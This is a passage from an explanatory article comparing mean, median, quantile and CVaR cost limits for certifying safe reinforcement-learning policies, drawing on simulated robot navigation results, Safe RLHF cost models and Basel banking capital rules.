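A tester could apply the same idea to a finished policy, but two weaknesses of EMCC would remain. It counts only the longest run, so ten stays of 20 steps score the same as one. It also depends on batch size. Some algorithms in their experiments collect ten episodes at a time and others collect one, and the largest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value even if the episodes are alike.

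### Language models and learned costs

Researchers have also applied a limit on mean cost to language models. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2024, trains a reward model on human comparisons of how helpful answers are and a cost model on comparisons of how harmless they are. The language model then learns to maximise its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. Each episode is one answer to one prompt.

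The cost model learns from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of preferences. If two answers have costs $C_1$ and $C_2$, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is $1/(1 + e^{C_1 - C_2})$. Labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe set the zero point, so a positive cost means unsafe and a negative cost means safe.

The mean is a weaker criterion for a model's answers than for a robot's episodes, because answers can have negative costs. A very harmless answer can completely cancel the cost of a harmful one, whereas a robot's harmless episode has a cost of 0 and can only dilute the cost of a harmful episode. If half of a model's answers have a cost of 3 and the other half have a cost of −3, the mean is 0 and the model meets a limit of 0, although half of its answers are unsafe.

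Li and colleagues also argue that the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution of costs, whereas true safety costs often have a long upper tail because one violation leads to others. The learned mean is then too low. On the Goal task, a policy trained on such a cost model had a learned mean cost of 0.12, just above the learned limit of 0, but its true mean cost was 26.97, above the true budget of 20.

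The proposed remedy is to train the cost model to push unsafe episodes above a positive margin instead of just above zero, which gives the learned distribution a heavier upper tail. The policy's true mean cost fell to 18.50, although the cost model's accuracy at telling safe episodes from unsafe ones rose only from 85% to 87%. Two cost models can therefore classify episodes about equally well even when one gives a much worse estimate of the mean.

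They also compared their method with Safe RLHF on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model as the judge. The trained model's win rate rose from 76.5% to 82.1% on harmlessness and from 79.4% to 80.7% on helpfulness. The method takes the tail into account to estimate the mean correctly, but the constraint is still on the mean. The mean costs were −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −3.03 for the new method, and one cannot tell from either figure what share of the answers had a cost above 0.

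## How often do policies that are safe on average fail in the tail?

Few papers report the tail of the cost distribution, and their results come from simulated robots. In navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid hazards, policies whose mean cost is within budget usually exceed the budget in the tail, often several times over. In locomotion tasks, where a robot has to obey a speed limit, they usually stay within it. Much of the published evidence concerns policies whose mean cost also exceeds the budget. A mean limit already rejects those policies, so they aren't evidence of tail failures that a mean limit would miss.

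### An early example

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to drive to a goal past hazards in fixed positions. They set a cost budget of 15, trained each algorithm with three seeds and ran each final policy 100 times. The table shows results for SAC, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, and for two algorithms that try to keep the mean cost within budget. SAC-Lagrangian adds an adjustable cost penalty to SAC, and CPO restricts each change to the policy so that the policy's predicted mean cost stays within budget.

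| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |

The penalty lowered SAC's mean cost to within budget but multiplied its tail cost by 2.5. SAC-Lagrangian's CVaR at 50% is exactly twice its mean, so the lower-cost half of its episodes had zero cost. Its CVaR at 10% is 9.9 times its mean, so the worst 30 of the 300 episodes account for about 99% of the total cost. Yang and colleagues pooled the three seeds before selecting the worst episodes, so most of those 30 may come from one bad policy.

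They also give a two-step example in which a policy's own randomness causes the overruns. An agent moves with probability 0.9 at each step, each move costs 1, and the budget is 1.95. The mean cost is 1.8, but the agent moves twice in 81% of episodes and so exceeds the budget by 0.05. The robot's overruns, by contrast, were rare and large.

### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail cost of five standard algorithms that all try to limit mean cost. They trained each policy for a million steps and tested it on 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25. PointGoal1 is the Goal task with eight hazards, PointGoal2 is a harder version, and PointButton1 is the Button task. The costs in the table are averages over runs, and the last column is the ratio of the two averages.

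| Algorithm | Task | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | CVaR / budget | CVaR / mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 4.2 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
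| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

Every CVaR exceeds the budget, by a factor of 4.4 to 18.2, but eight of the nine mean costs also exceed it, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. Only CPO on PointGoal1 is within budget on the mean and over it in the tail.

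The ratio of CVaR to mean, which is between 1 and 10, measures how concentrated the cost is. The three algorithms that earned the most reward on PointGoal1 have ratios of about 2.4, so most of their cost comes from outside the worst tenth of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2 has a ratio of 8.9. Its robot earned no reward and spent little time in hazards in most episodes, but the ten worst episodes made up 89% of the total cost.

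Tetteh and Fleming used the same budget of 25 for the tail as for the mean. This makes the tail test stricter, since a policy with a mean of exactly 25 can pass it only if its worst episodes cost no more than the rest. The multiples of the budget therefore depend on a number that researchers chose for a different purpose. All nine results would still fail with a tail budget of 100, but with a budget of 140, all the PointGoal1 results except PPO-Lagrangian's would pass, including CPO's.

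### Policies that passed on the mean

CPO's average of 19 on PointGoal1 may include a policy that exceeded the mean budget. Two further cases, SAC-Lagrangian and OQ-SAC, come from a later comparison in the same paper on PointPush1, the box-pushing task. Tetteh and Fleming adapted OQ-SAC from earlier work to penalise tail costs during training.

| Algorithm on PointPush1 | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Standard deviation of CVaR across seeds |
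|---|---|---|---|---|
| OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 139 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | 18 |

Tetteh and Fleming use the OQ-SAC result to illustrate why a policy with a low mean cost may not be safe in the tail. They report a CVaR-to-mean ratio of 10.2, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because they divided rounded figures. The true ratio must be between 9.9 and 10, so almost all of the cost fell in the worst ten episodes of each hundred.

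This example has a problem, because at least one of the three OQ-SAC policies also failed on the mean. Their CVaRs average 204 with a standard deviation of 139, so at least one must be 301 or more. That policy's mean cost must be at least a tenth of its CVaR, or 30, which is over budget.

The SAC-Lagrangian result is better evidence. The three CVaRs average 76 with a standard deviation of 18, so none can be below 49. The mean costs average 8, and each is at least a tenth of its run's CVaR, so none can be above 16. All three policies therefore had a mean cost within the budget but a CVaR of about twice the budget or more.

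In all three cases the robot barely did its task. CPO earned a reward of 2.9 on PointGoal1, where other algorithms earned 25, and neither algorithm earned any reward on PointPush1. A robot that mostly stays away from goals and hazards can have a low mean cost and still occasionally get stuck in a hazard.

The locomotion results are very different. Tetteh and Fleming tested three algorithms on four locomotion tasks, and the mean cost was within the budget of 25 in eight of the twelve cases. In all eight, the CVaR at 10% was also within budget, with a maximum of 18. These figures are averages over seeds, though, and in three of the eight cases at least one seed had a CVaR over budget. For OQ-SAC on one task, for example, four of five seeds passed and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3.

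### How often episodes exceed the budget

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, counted the episodes that went over the cost budget under policies that learn by copying recorded behaviour. One kind of policy, BC-Safe, copies only recordings whose cost is within budget, so its training data contain no failures. Another copies recordings that a filter selects using a learned safety score.

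Each of the fifteen tasks has five policies, trained with different seeds and tested on 100 episodes each. The upper limit on the exceedance probability comes from the pooled count over a task's 500 episodes, using a method that gives too low a limit at most 10% of the time. The budget is 20 for the first five tasks (locomotion) and 25 for the others. Means in bold are over budget.

| Task | BC-Safe: mean cost | BC-Safe: limit on exceedance | Filter: mean cost | Filter: limit on exceedance |
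|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 7.6% | 3 | 6.0% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 9.1% | 1 | 2.6% |
| Ant | 6 | 5.6% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Hopper | 18 | 24.6% | 3 | 4.5% |
| Swimmer | **37** | 48.6% | **59** | 42.7% |
| CarGoal1 | 9.0 | 14.7% | 7.9 | 11.7% |
| CarGoal2 | 16.4 | 25.2% | 19.4 | 26.2% |
| PointGoal1 | 12.6 | 22.1% | 8.7 | 17.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 21.4 | 35.0% | 20.8 | 31.8% |
| PointButton1 | 19.9 | 27.0% | 14.3 | 16.6% |
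| PointButton2 | **32.9** | 44.3% | **28.4** | 37.5% |
| CarButton1 | 22.3 | 27.2% | 14.6 | 20.6% |
| CarButton2 | 22.3 | 26.0% | 19.1 | 24.8% |
| PointCircle1 | 4.7 | 8.5% | 17.5 | 28.9% |
| PointCircle2 | **44.2** | 64.8% | **87.2** | 86.7% |

Across all fifteen tasks combined, the upper limit on the share of episodes that exceed the budget is 24.3% for BC-Safe, 22.4% for the filter and 62.7% for policies that copy every recording. Haroon and Fleming conclude that about a quarter of episodes exceed the budget even when a policy learns only from safe episodes. They attribute this to the mean criterion, which does not constrain the tail. The 24.3% includes three tasks on which BC-Safe also fails the mean criterion. On the other twelve, its upper limits range from 5.6% to 35% and average 19%.

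On PointGoal2, a limit of 35% corresponds to about 160 of the 500 episodes, or 32%. BC-Safe passes on both the mean and the median for this task, although almost a third of its episodes are over budget. On CarGoal1, its mean cost is barely a third of the budget, but about one episode in eight still exceeds the budget. These policies also do more of their tasks than those on PointPush1. On PointGoal2, BC-Safe earned about half the reward of policies that copied every recording.

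The counts are enough to show that some policies fail in the tail, though they don't show how large the overruns were. Because CVaR is never below the matching quantile, a policy with more than 10% of its episodes over budget also fails on CVaR at 10%. In the pooled test episodes, BC-Safe fails this way on eight of the twelve tasks where it passes on the mean. The other four are three locomotion tasks and PointCircle1. Because the episodes are pooled, these results describe a policy picked at random from the five seeds, and a particular policy may be better or worse.

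Copying only safe recordings fails to prevent overruns partly because a recording with a cost of 24 counts as safe, just as one with a cost of 0 does. A policy that copies many recordings near the limit will sometimes go over it. Copying is also imperfect, and a small error can take the robot into situations that the safe recordings don't cover.

Jung and colleagues found a similar rate with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. They trained it with a budget of 15 in three navigation environments, using ten seeds. The mean cost stayed close to 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded the budget. They counted overruns in the most recent 100 episodes during training, so the 35% figure describes a policy that was still changing.

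A reader can't work out how often a policy exceeds its cost budget from a published mean and standard deviation by assuming that costs are normally distributed. Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption on policies they had trained to keep the probability of exceeding the budget below 2%. In their version of PointGoal1, the budget was typically five standard deviations above the mean cost, so a normal distribution would imply an overrun in fewer than one in a million episodes. The actual rate was roughly 1%, about 30,000 times as high. In a locomotion task, the normal distribution understated the rate by a factor of two million.

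### What the median shows about a failed policy

Haroon and Fleming later ran another 2,000 episodes for each of the 75 policies trained with their filter, to certify the mean cost. Fifteen of the policies failed, and in eight of those the median episode was over budget. They conclude that these policies had learned unsafe behaviour rather than just being occasionally unlucky.

The five seeds for PointCircle1 include both kinds of failure. Three policies had mean costs between 4.7 and 7.3. A fourth had a mean of 59.1 and a median of 54, so it was over budget in a typical episode. The fifth had a mean of 27.6 and a median of 14, so it was within budget in a typical episode, but a minority of high-cost episodes pushed its mean over budget.

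The median helps diagnose a policy that has already failed. If the median cost is over budget, a tester can quickly find the fault in ordinary episodes, since the chance that five episodes in a row all stay within budget is less than 1 in 32. If the median is within budget, the tester has to look for unusual episodes. Seven of the fifteen failed policies would have passed if the median had been the pass criterion. The failures were concentrated in a few tasks, and on eleven of the fifteen tasks all five seeds had a mean cost within budget.

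An experiment by Tetteh and Fleming shows that the median can also rank policies in the wrong order. They varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

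The policy for eight hazards fails on the median because only 34% of its episodes are within budget. The policy for sixteen hazards passes, although its worst episodes have more than twice the cost of the eight-hazard policy's worst. The policy for two hazards has the highest share of episodes within budget, but its six episodes over budget have an average cost of at least 177. With one seed per setting, the experiment can't show how the number of hazards affects the tail in general, but it shows that a higher share of safe episodes doesn't guarantee a lower cost in the unsafe ones.

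### How much depends on training and testing

The navigation policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested may have been undertrained. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 55 on PointGoal1 after a million steps, whereas Li and colleagues reported a mean of 20.70 for the same algorithm on a Goal task. Longer training might have brought more of them within the mean budget, but its effect on the tail is unknown.

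McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for five million steps with ten seeds, using episodes shortened to 400 steps and a cost budget of 10. SAC-Lagrangian again failed on the mean, with a mean cost of 15.5 on PointGoal1 and 19.7 on PointButton1. Its CVaR at 25% was 31.0 and 36.1, respectively.

These tails cover the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth, which may partly explain why they look milder. The total cost of the worst tenth can't exceed that of the worst quarter, so the CVaR at 10% can be at most 2.5 times the CVaR at 25%. On PointGoal1, the CVaR at 10% must be between 3.1 and 7.8 times the budget, which is consistent with the 4.6 that Tetteh and Fleming found for the same algorithm. On PointButton1, it can be at most 9.0 times the budget, below the 9.8 in their later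 comparison, so the tail there was at least slightly milder.

Another weakness is that each CVaR from Tetteh and Fleming averages only ten episodes per run. Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain assumptions, the relative variance of a CVaR estimate is inversely proportional to the number of episodes in the tail. Halving the relative error would therefore take about 400 test episodes per run instead of 100.

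This makes the size of the tails uncertain but is unlikely to change the verdicts. Suppose CPO's policies on PointGoal1 had a true CVaR of 25 because they cost 1,000 in 0.25% of episodes and nothing in the rest. Three tests of 100 episodes would give an average CVaR of 139 or more only if at least five of the 300 episodes cost 1,000, which has a probability of about 0.1%.

Using too few seeds is a more serious problem when comparing algorithms. Tangri and Calliess trained 30 seeds per algorithm. On the PointGoal task, one algorithm that limits CVaR met their 2% limit on exceedance in 47% of seeds. With only three seeds, there would have been a 10% chance that all passed and a 15% chance that all failed.

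## When is the tail the right thing to limit?

Whether a few very high-cost episodes should count against a policy depends on how harm varies with cost. An episode that costs 1,000 may do ten times as much harm as one that costs 100, the same harm, or a thousand times as much. Each case calls for a different pass criterion.

### Harms that add up

The case for limiting the mean is strongest when harm adds up across episodes. Suppose each step in a hazard scratches a warehouse floor, and the owner pays a fixed amount to repair each scratch. Over $n$ episodes, the expected bill is proportional to $n$ times the mean cost. If the episodes are independent, the standard deviation of the bill grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the bill becomes more predictable relative to its size as $n$ grows.

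Policy B costs 100 in 10% of episodes and policy C costs 1,000 in 1%, so both have a mean cost of 10. Over a million episodes, each has an expected total of 10 million, with a standard deviation of 0.3% of that total for B and 1% for C, so the owner has little reason to prefer either. A tail limit would favour policy A, which costs 20 in every episode and would double the repair bill.

This argument fails if bad episodes happen together. A software fault or an icy morning can affect every robot in a fleet at once, and then the total varies far more than calculated. The argument also fails if a single bad episode ends the operation. Wachi and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whereas real agents often can't recover on their own after a catastrophic action. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk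 Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, object to mean limits because the worst outcomes can cause irrecoverable damage.

### Typical behaviour and faulty readings

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car's average behaviour is not to crash. They use this question to criticise expected cost, but it is a better objection to the median. A car that crashes once in a million trips has a mean number of crashes per trip above zero, and a regulator can demand a lower mean. The median is zero for any car that crashes on fewer than half of its trips.

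The median describes what a user will usually experience, and it is very resistant to bad data. Suppose every one of 100 test episodes has a true cost of 5, but a faulty sensor records one of them as 1,000. The recorded mean is about 15 and the CVaR at 10% is 104.5, so a harmless policy fails a tail limit of 25. The median is still 5, and would be even with 49 faulty readings.

The median would also be 5 if the robot really had spent an episode inside a hazard. A tester who checks the logs can correct the faulty reading, and then the mean and the CVaR are both 5 as well. A median limit on safety is therefore justified only if faulty readings are common, the tester can't check them, and real failures are known to be mild. If fewer than 5% of readings are faulty, a 95% quantile protects well enough against them and permits far fewer failures than the median.

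### Limits that matter more than the overrun

Suppose cost is the energy a delivery drone needs for a flight, and the budget is its battery capacity. The drone will come down whether it needs 1% or 30% more energy than the battery holds. If every overrun does the same harm, the expected harm is the harm from one overrun multiplied by the probability of an overrun. Limiting a quantile of cost to the budget is then the same as limiting expected harm.

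A quantile limit also works with a crude cost scale. In Majumdar and Pavone's view, limiting the probability of exceeding a cost threshold suits yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not outcomes that vary in severity.

A quantile does not measure how large the costs above it are. For example, one controller might cost 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another might cost 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises this quantile chooses the second, despite its 20% chance of catastrophe. Minimising the 90% quantile would prevent that choice, but would still ignore a catastrophe with a probability below 10%.

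### Severity beyond the limit

CVaR suits a tester who wants to limit both how often bad episodes happen and how bad they are. It also has a second interpretation, which provides a stronger argument for using it. As Majumdar and Pavone explain, a large class of risk measures, including CVaR, can be written as a mean cost under the least favourable of a set of alternative probabilities. For CVaR at 10%,

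$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}(C) = \max_{Q \le 10P} E_Q[C],$$

where $P$ gives the probabilities of the possible episodes during testing, and $Q$ is any other set of probabilities that makes no episode more than ten times as likely.

A limit of 25 on CVaR at 10% therefore guarantees that the mean will stay at or below 25 even if difficult layouts become up to ten times as common after release. If the share of catastrophic episodes under policy C rose from 1% to 10%, its mean cost would rise from 10 to 100, which is its CVaR in the test. The guarantee covers changes in how often known situations occur, but not situations that could not have occurred in the test.

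### Can a better harm scale replace a tail measure?

The mean may be able to account for severe failures if the tester measures harm properly, although people who favour tail measures often argue that it can't. Suppose harm equals cost squared. Policy B's mean harm is then $0.1 \times 100^2 = 1{,}000$, while policy C's is $0.01 \times 1{,}000^2 = 10{,}000$. Mean harm therefore distinguishes the two policies, even though they have the same mean cost and the same CVaR at 10%.

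It is hard to know which scale to use. The table shows each policy's mean harm divided by the harm of an episode that costs exactly 25, where harm is cost raised to different powers. A policy fails if its value is above 1, and these values are in bold. Policy D costs 30 in 60% of episodes, and policy E costs 300 in 10%.

| Policy | Harm = cost | Harm = cost$^{1.5}$ | Harm = cost$^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
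| A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | **1.60** |
| C | 0.40 | **2.53** | **16.00** |
| D | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| E | **1.20** | **4.16** | **14.40** |

C fails if the exponent is above about 1.25, and B fails if it is above about 1.66, so a tester who can't say whether the right exponent is 1.5 or 2 can't say whether B is safe. The scale most needs to be reliable at the extremes, where people have the least experience of the harm.

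Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting the cost in this way can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally. However, CVaR also requires a trustworthy cost scale, since doubling the cost of the worst episodes roughly doubles CVaR. They begin their own theory by assuming that costs are amounts of money.

If the harm scale is sound and the probabilities are reliable, the mean is enough for a decision-maker who cares about expected harm, even when some failures are severe. A tail measure is useful when the probabilities may change after release, or when the tester trusts the scale to rank failures but doubts that it gives the worst ones enough weight. In the second case, CVaR is a rough correction.

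### Coherence, or what happens when robots work together

Another argument concerns how risks combine. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called a measure coherent if it has all four. To apply these properties to robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's potential costs. The size of the deposit, $\rho(C)$, is the measure of risk.

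- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another in every situation, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every possible cost adds the same amount to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a constant multiplies the deposit by the same constant.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, so $\rho(C_1 + C_2) \le \rho(C_1) + \rho(C_2)$.

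Quantiles have the first three properties but not subadditivity. Suppose two independent robots each have a 4% chance of costing 100 and otherwise cost nothing. The 95% quantile is 0 for each robot, so neither needs a deposit on its own. The probability that at least one of them fails is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.8%, so the 95% quantile of their combined cost is 100, and together they need a deposit of 100. With twenty such robots, the probability of at least one failure is 56%, and even the median of the combined cost is 100.

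CVaR is subadditive, which means the CVaR of a combined cost is never more than the sum of the individual CVaRs. At 5%, it is 80 for each robot and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160. A reviewer who approves robots one at a time can therefore still limit the CVaR of the whole fleet. If each of twenty robots has a CVaR of at most 25, the CVaR of their combined cost is at most 500, whether or not their failures are independent. Limits on each robot's 95% quantile don't work this way, because the 95% quantile of the combined cost can exceed the sum of the individual quantiles.

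*Subadditivity re-examined*, a paper on value at risk in finance, finds that quantiles are subadditive in most practical applications and concludes that coherence alone does not justify choosing a more complicated measure. That conclusion may not hold for robots. In the example, subadditivity fails because each robot's cost jumps from 0 to 100, and policies with rare, severe failures have costs of this kind.

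Majumdar and Pavone add two more properties. Robots with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit, and combining two costs that always rise and fall together should not reduce the total deposit. They recommend that robots use only measures with all six properties, but concede that subadditivity may mean little for low-level control. A humanoid robot, for example, can't separate the task of staying upright from the task of looking at a target.

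CVaR has all six properties, but so do the mean and the worst possible cost. The argument therefore counts against quantiles, including the median, but does not favour CVaR over the mean.

Adding a variance penalty to the mean can also favor the worse controller. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and a second has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The first is never worse and is better in one situation, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, because the cost of 1 increases the variance.

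Tangri and Calliess's limit, which is based on Cantelli's inequality, has the same flaw. To guarantee that at most 5% of episodes reach the budget, it requires the mean cost plus 4.36 standard deviations to be within the budget. This sum is 7.4 for the first controller and 6.4 for the second, so with a budget of 7, the better controller fails and the worse one passes. The limit errs on the side of caution here, since neither controller's cost ever exceeds 4.

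### What banking regulators did

The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks must hold to absorb trading losses. Under its earlier rules, banks that used their own models based this amount on value at risk, the 99% quantile of losses. The Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that this measure didn't capture tail risk and gave banks an incentive to take it on. For example, a trade that loses 1,000 with probability 0.5% and otherwise loses nothing has a value at risk of 0.

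The committee proposed using expected shortfall at 97.5% instead, which for this trade is 200, and adopted expected shortfall in its revised standard (Basel Committee, 2016). According to the 2013 proposal, the new level captures a broadly similar amount of risk to the old one. For normally distributed losses, the old measure is 2.33 standard deviations and the new one is 2.34. The change therefore has little effect on a bank with such losses but requires more capital from a bank whose losses have a heavy tail.

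The committee also changed the data, requiring banks to calculate expected shortfall as if their current investments were going through a severe 12-month period of market stress. The equivalent for a robot would be testing it under the hardest conditions it is likely to face, which can matter as much as the choice of summary measure. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) estimates that the revised rules raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average compared with the previous framework. This figure covers all the changes, so it doesn't show the effect of expected shortfall alone.

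The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still requires a quantile, value at risk at 99.9% over one year, for losses that occur when a borrower defaults. Few banks may end up using the new measure, expected shortfall, in their own models. Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the regulators' standardised method instead (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Temporary relief in June did little to encourage banks in Europe to use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*), and risk managers expect further reforms to increase adoption only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). The rules for internal models include many other demanding tests, so low adoption is weak evidence against expected shortfall itself.

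In the banking reform, a regulator found a quantile limit easy to exploit and replaced it with a tail average. That doesn't show that a tail average is the right pass criterion for a robot's policy, because capital can cover a bank's loss after it happens but can't undo an injury.

### Objections to CVaR

Rama Cont and colleagues argued in 2010 that estimates of expected shortfall are too sensitive to extreme observations. With the faulty sensor described earlier, for example, one bad reading out of 100 raised the CVaR at 10% from 5 to 104.5 but left the 90% quantile at 5.

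Quantiles are fragile in a different way, because a small change in probabilities can move them a long way. Suppose a policy costs 1,000 in exactly 5% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its 95% quantile is 0. If the share of bad episodes rises to 5.1%, the quantile jumps to 1,000. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove limits on how far other measures can move in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. If costs lie between 0 and 1,000 and the probability of staying at or below any given cost changes by at most 0.1 percentage points, the mean changes by at most 1 and the CVaR at 10% by at most 10. Quantiles have no such limit. A tester has some reason to prefer a quantile if the main worry is wrong cost readings, but should prefer CVaR, or better still the mean, if it is slightly wrong probabilities.

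The Basel Committee lists stability as an advantage of expected shortfall, which it says is often less sensitive to extreme outliers than the old 99% quantile. This is plausible because the committee compared the two measures at different levels. In 250 days of data, expected shortfall at 97.5% averages roughly the six worst days, while the 99% quantile depends on about the third worst.

Another objection concerns backtesting, the comparison of a bank's forecasts with its later losses. A quantile is simple to backtest because the tester only has to count how often losses exceed it. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* counts the days, out of 250, on which a loss exceeds the bank's 99% value at risk. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 such days. Up to four put the bank in a green zone, and ten or more put it in a red zone, where the supervisor raises its capital requirement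 or may ban the model. Regulators therefore set capital using expected shortfall but still check the models using value at risk.

A tester can compare forecasts of a mean by their squared error, because the true mean has the lowest average squared error. A similar penalty exists for quantiles, but the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011 that none exists for expected shortfall (CVaR) on its own. For example, a policy might cost 0 in 95% of episodes on dry days and 50 in the other 5%, but always cost 25 on wet days. Its CVaR at 10% is 25 in both kinds of weather. If a suitable penalty existed, a forecast of 25 would have the lowest average penalty on dry days and on wet days, and therefore also over an equal mixture of the two. But the worst 10% of episodes in the mixture is made up of the 2.5% of all episodes that cost 50 and another 7.5% that cost 25, so the CVaR is 31.25.

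Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 with ways to check a model of expected shortfall without such a penalty. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that a suitable penalty exists for a quantile and the expected shortfall together. The objection also matters less for learned policies, because a tester can run the same policy many times under the same conditions and estimate its CVaR directly, whereas a bank makes a new forecast each day and observes one result. The objection becomes relevant again after release if conditions change from day to day.

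The weather example also shows a practical problem with CVaR. With a budget of 25, the policy passes in dry weather and in wet weather but fails when the tester combines them. This can't happen with a limit on the mean or on a quantile. For example, if at most 5% of episodes go over budget in each kind of weather, at most 5% do so overall. Majumdar and Pavone describe a similar case, where a robot's plan is unacceptable at the start but acceptable after the first step, whatever happens in that step. They recommend applying the risk measure step by step, working back from the end of the episode, which removes the inconsistency. They acknowledge that the result is harder to interpret than the CVaR of the total cost.

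The choice of tail level is also somewhat arbitrary, although it decides whether C looks worse than B. Kim and colleagues use a broader family, called spectral risk measures,

$$\rho_\sigma(C) = \int_0^1 q_u\,\sigma(u)\,du,$$

where $q_u$ is a quantile of cost and $\sigma$ is a weight that never falls as $u$ rises and has an average of 1. A constant weight gives the mean, and a weight of 10 on the top tenth and 0 elsewhere gives CVaR at 10%. A weight that rises gradually avoids a sudden cutoff, but the designer still has to choose how fast it rises. Majumdar and Pavone suggest inferring the weights from how people judge risks in the same application.

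Finally, strict tail limits can reduce the useful work a robot does, as in the three-route example from Jiang and colleagues. At the extreme, as Majumdar and Pavone put it, a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage". Rejecting a policy can also cause harm that its episode cost doesn't include. If a hospital rejects a delivery robot, staff have to carry the supplies, and they have accidents too. A sensible tail budget accounts for the tail risk of whatever the robot would replace.

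### Setting a tail budget alongside a mean budget

A tester who cares about both total harm and severe failures can limit both the mean and the CVaR. CVaR at 10% always lies between the mean and ten times the mean, so with a mean budget of 25, the tail budget has to be between 25 and 250 for both limits to matter.

One way to choose a number in that range is to start, as the Basel Committee did, from a distribution that seems acceptable. Suppose the tester would barely accept a policy whose costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 25, so that high costs become steadily rarer. Its CVaR at 10% is $25 \times (1 + \ln 10)$, or about 83. With a tail budget of 83, policies A and D pass both limits, while B and C pass only the mean limit. The SAC-Lagrangian policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on the box-pushing task had an average CVaR of 76, which is within this budget.

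Alternatively, the tester can set the tail budget from the number of catastrophes they would tolerate. If a catastrophe costs 1,000 and at most one episode in 200 may be catastrophic, the tail budget is $0.005 \times 1{,}000 / 0.1 = 50$, and the box-pushing policies fail. A tester who mainly fears that hard situations will become more common can instead use the same budget for the tail as for the mean. This justifies Tetteh and Fleming's choice of 25 for both, but only if the tester considers a tenfold increase in such situations realistic.

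A tester could limit a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR instead of limiting each separately. Such an average is itself a spectral risk measure, and Huang and colleagues show that its sensitivity to errors in the probabilities is at most the weighted average of the two sensitivities. However, a low mean can compensate for a bad tail. For example, a policy with a mean of 9.8 and a CVaR of 98 would fail separate limits of 25 on the mean and 83 on the CVaR, but it would pass a limit of 54, the midpoint of those limits, on the equally weighted average.

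Separate limits also let the tester treat harms differently. A warehouse operator could limit the mean number of scratches on the floor, where only the total matters, and set a much stricter limit on the probability of hitting a person. Combining both into a single cost would require someone to decide how many scratches are as bad as an injury.

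## What can test episodes prove about the median or a high quantile?

After choosing a criterion and a budget, testers must judge an unknown distribution of costs from a limited number of episodes. This is easiest for the median and other quantiles, because a limit on a quantile is a limit on how often episodes go over budget, and testers can count the episodes that do.

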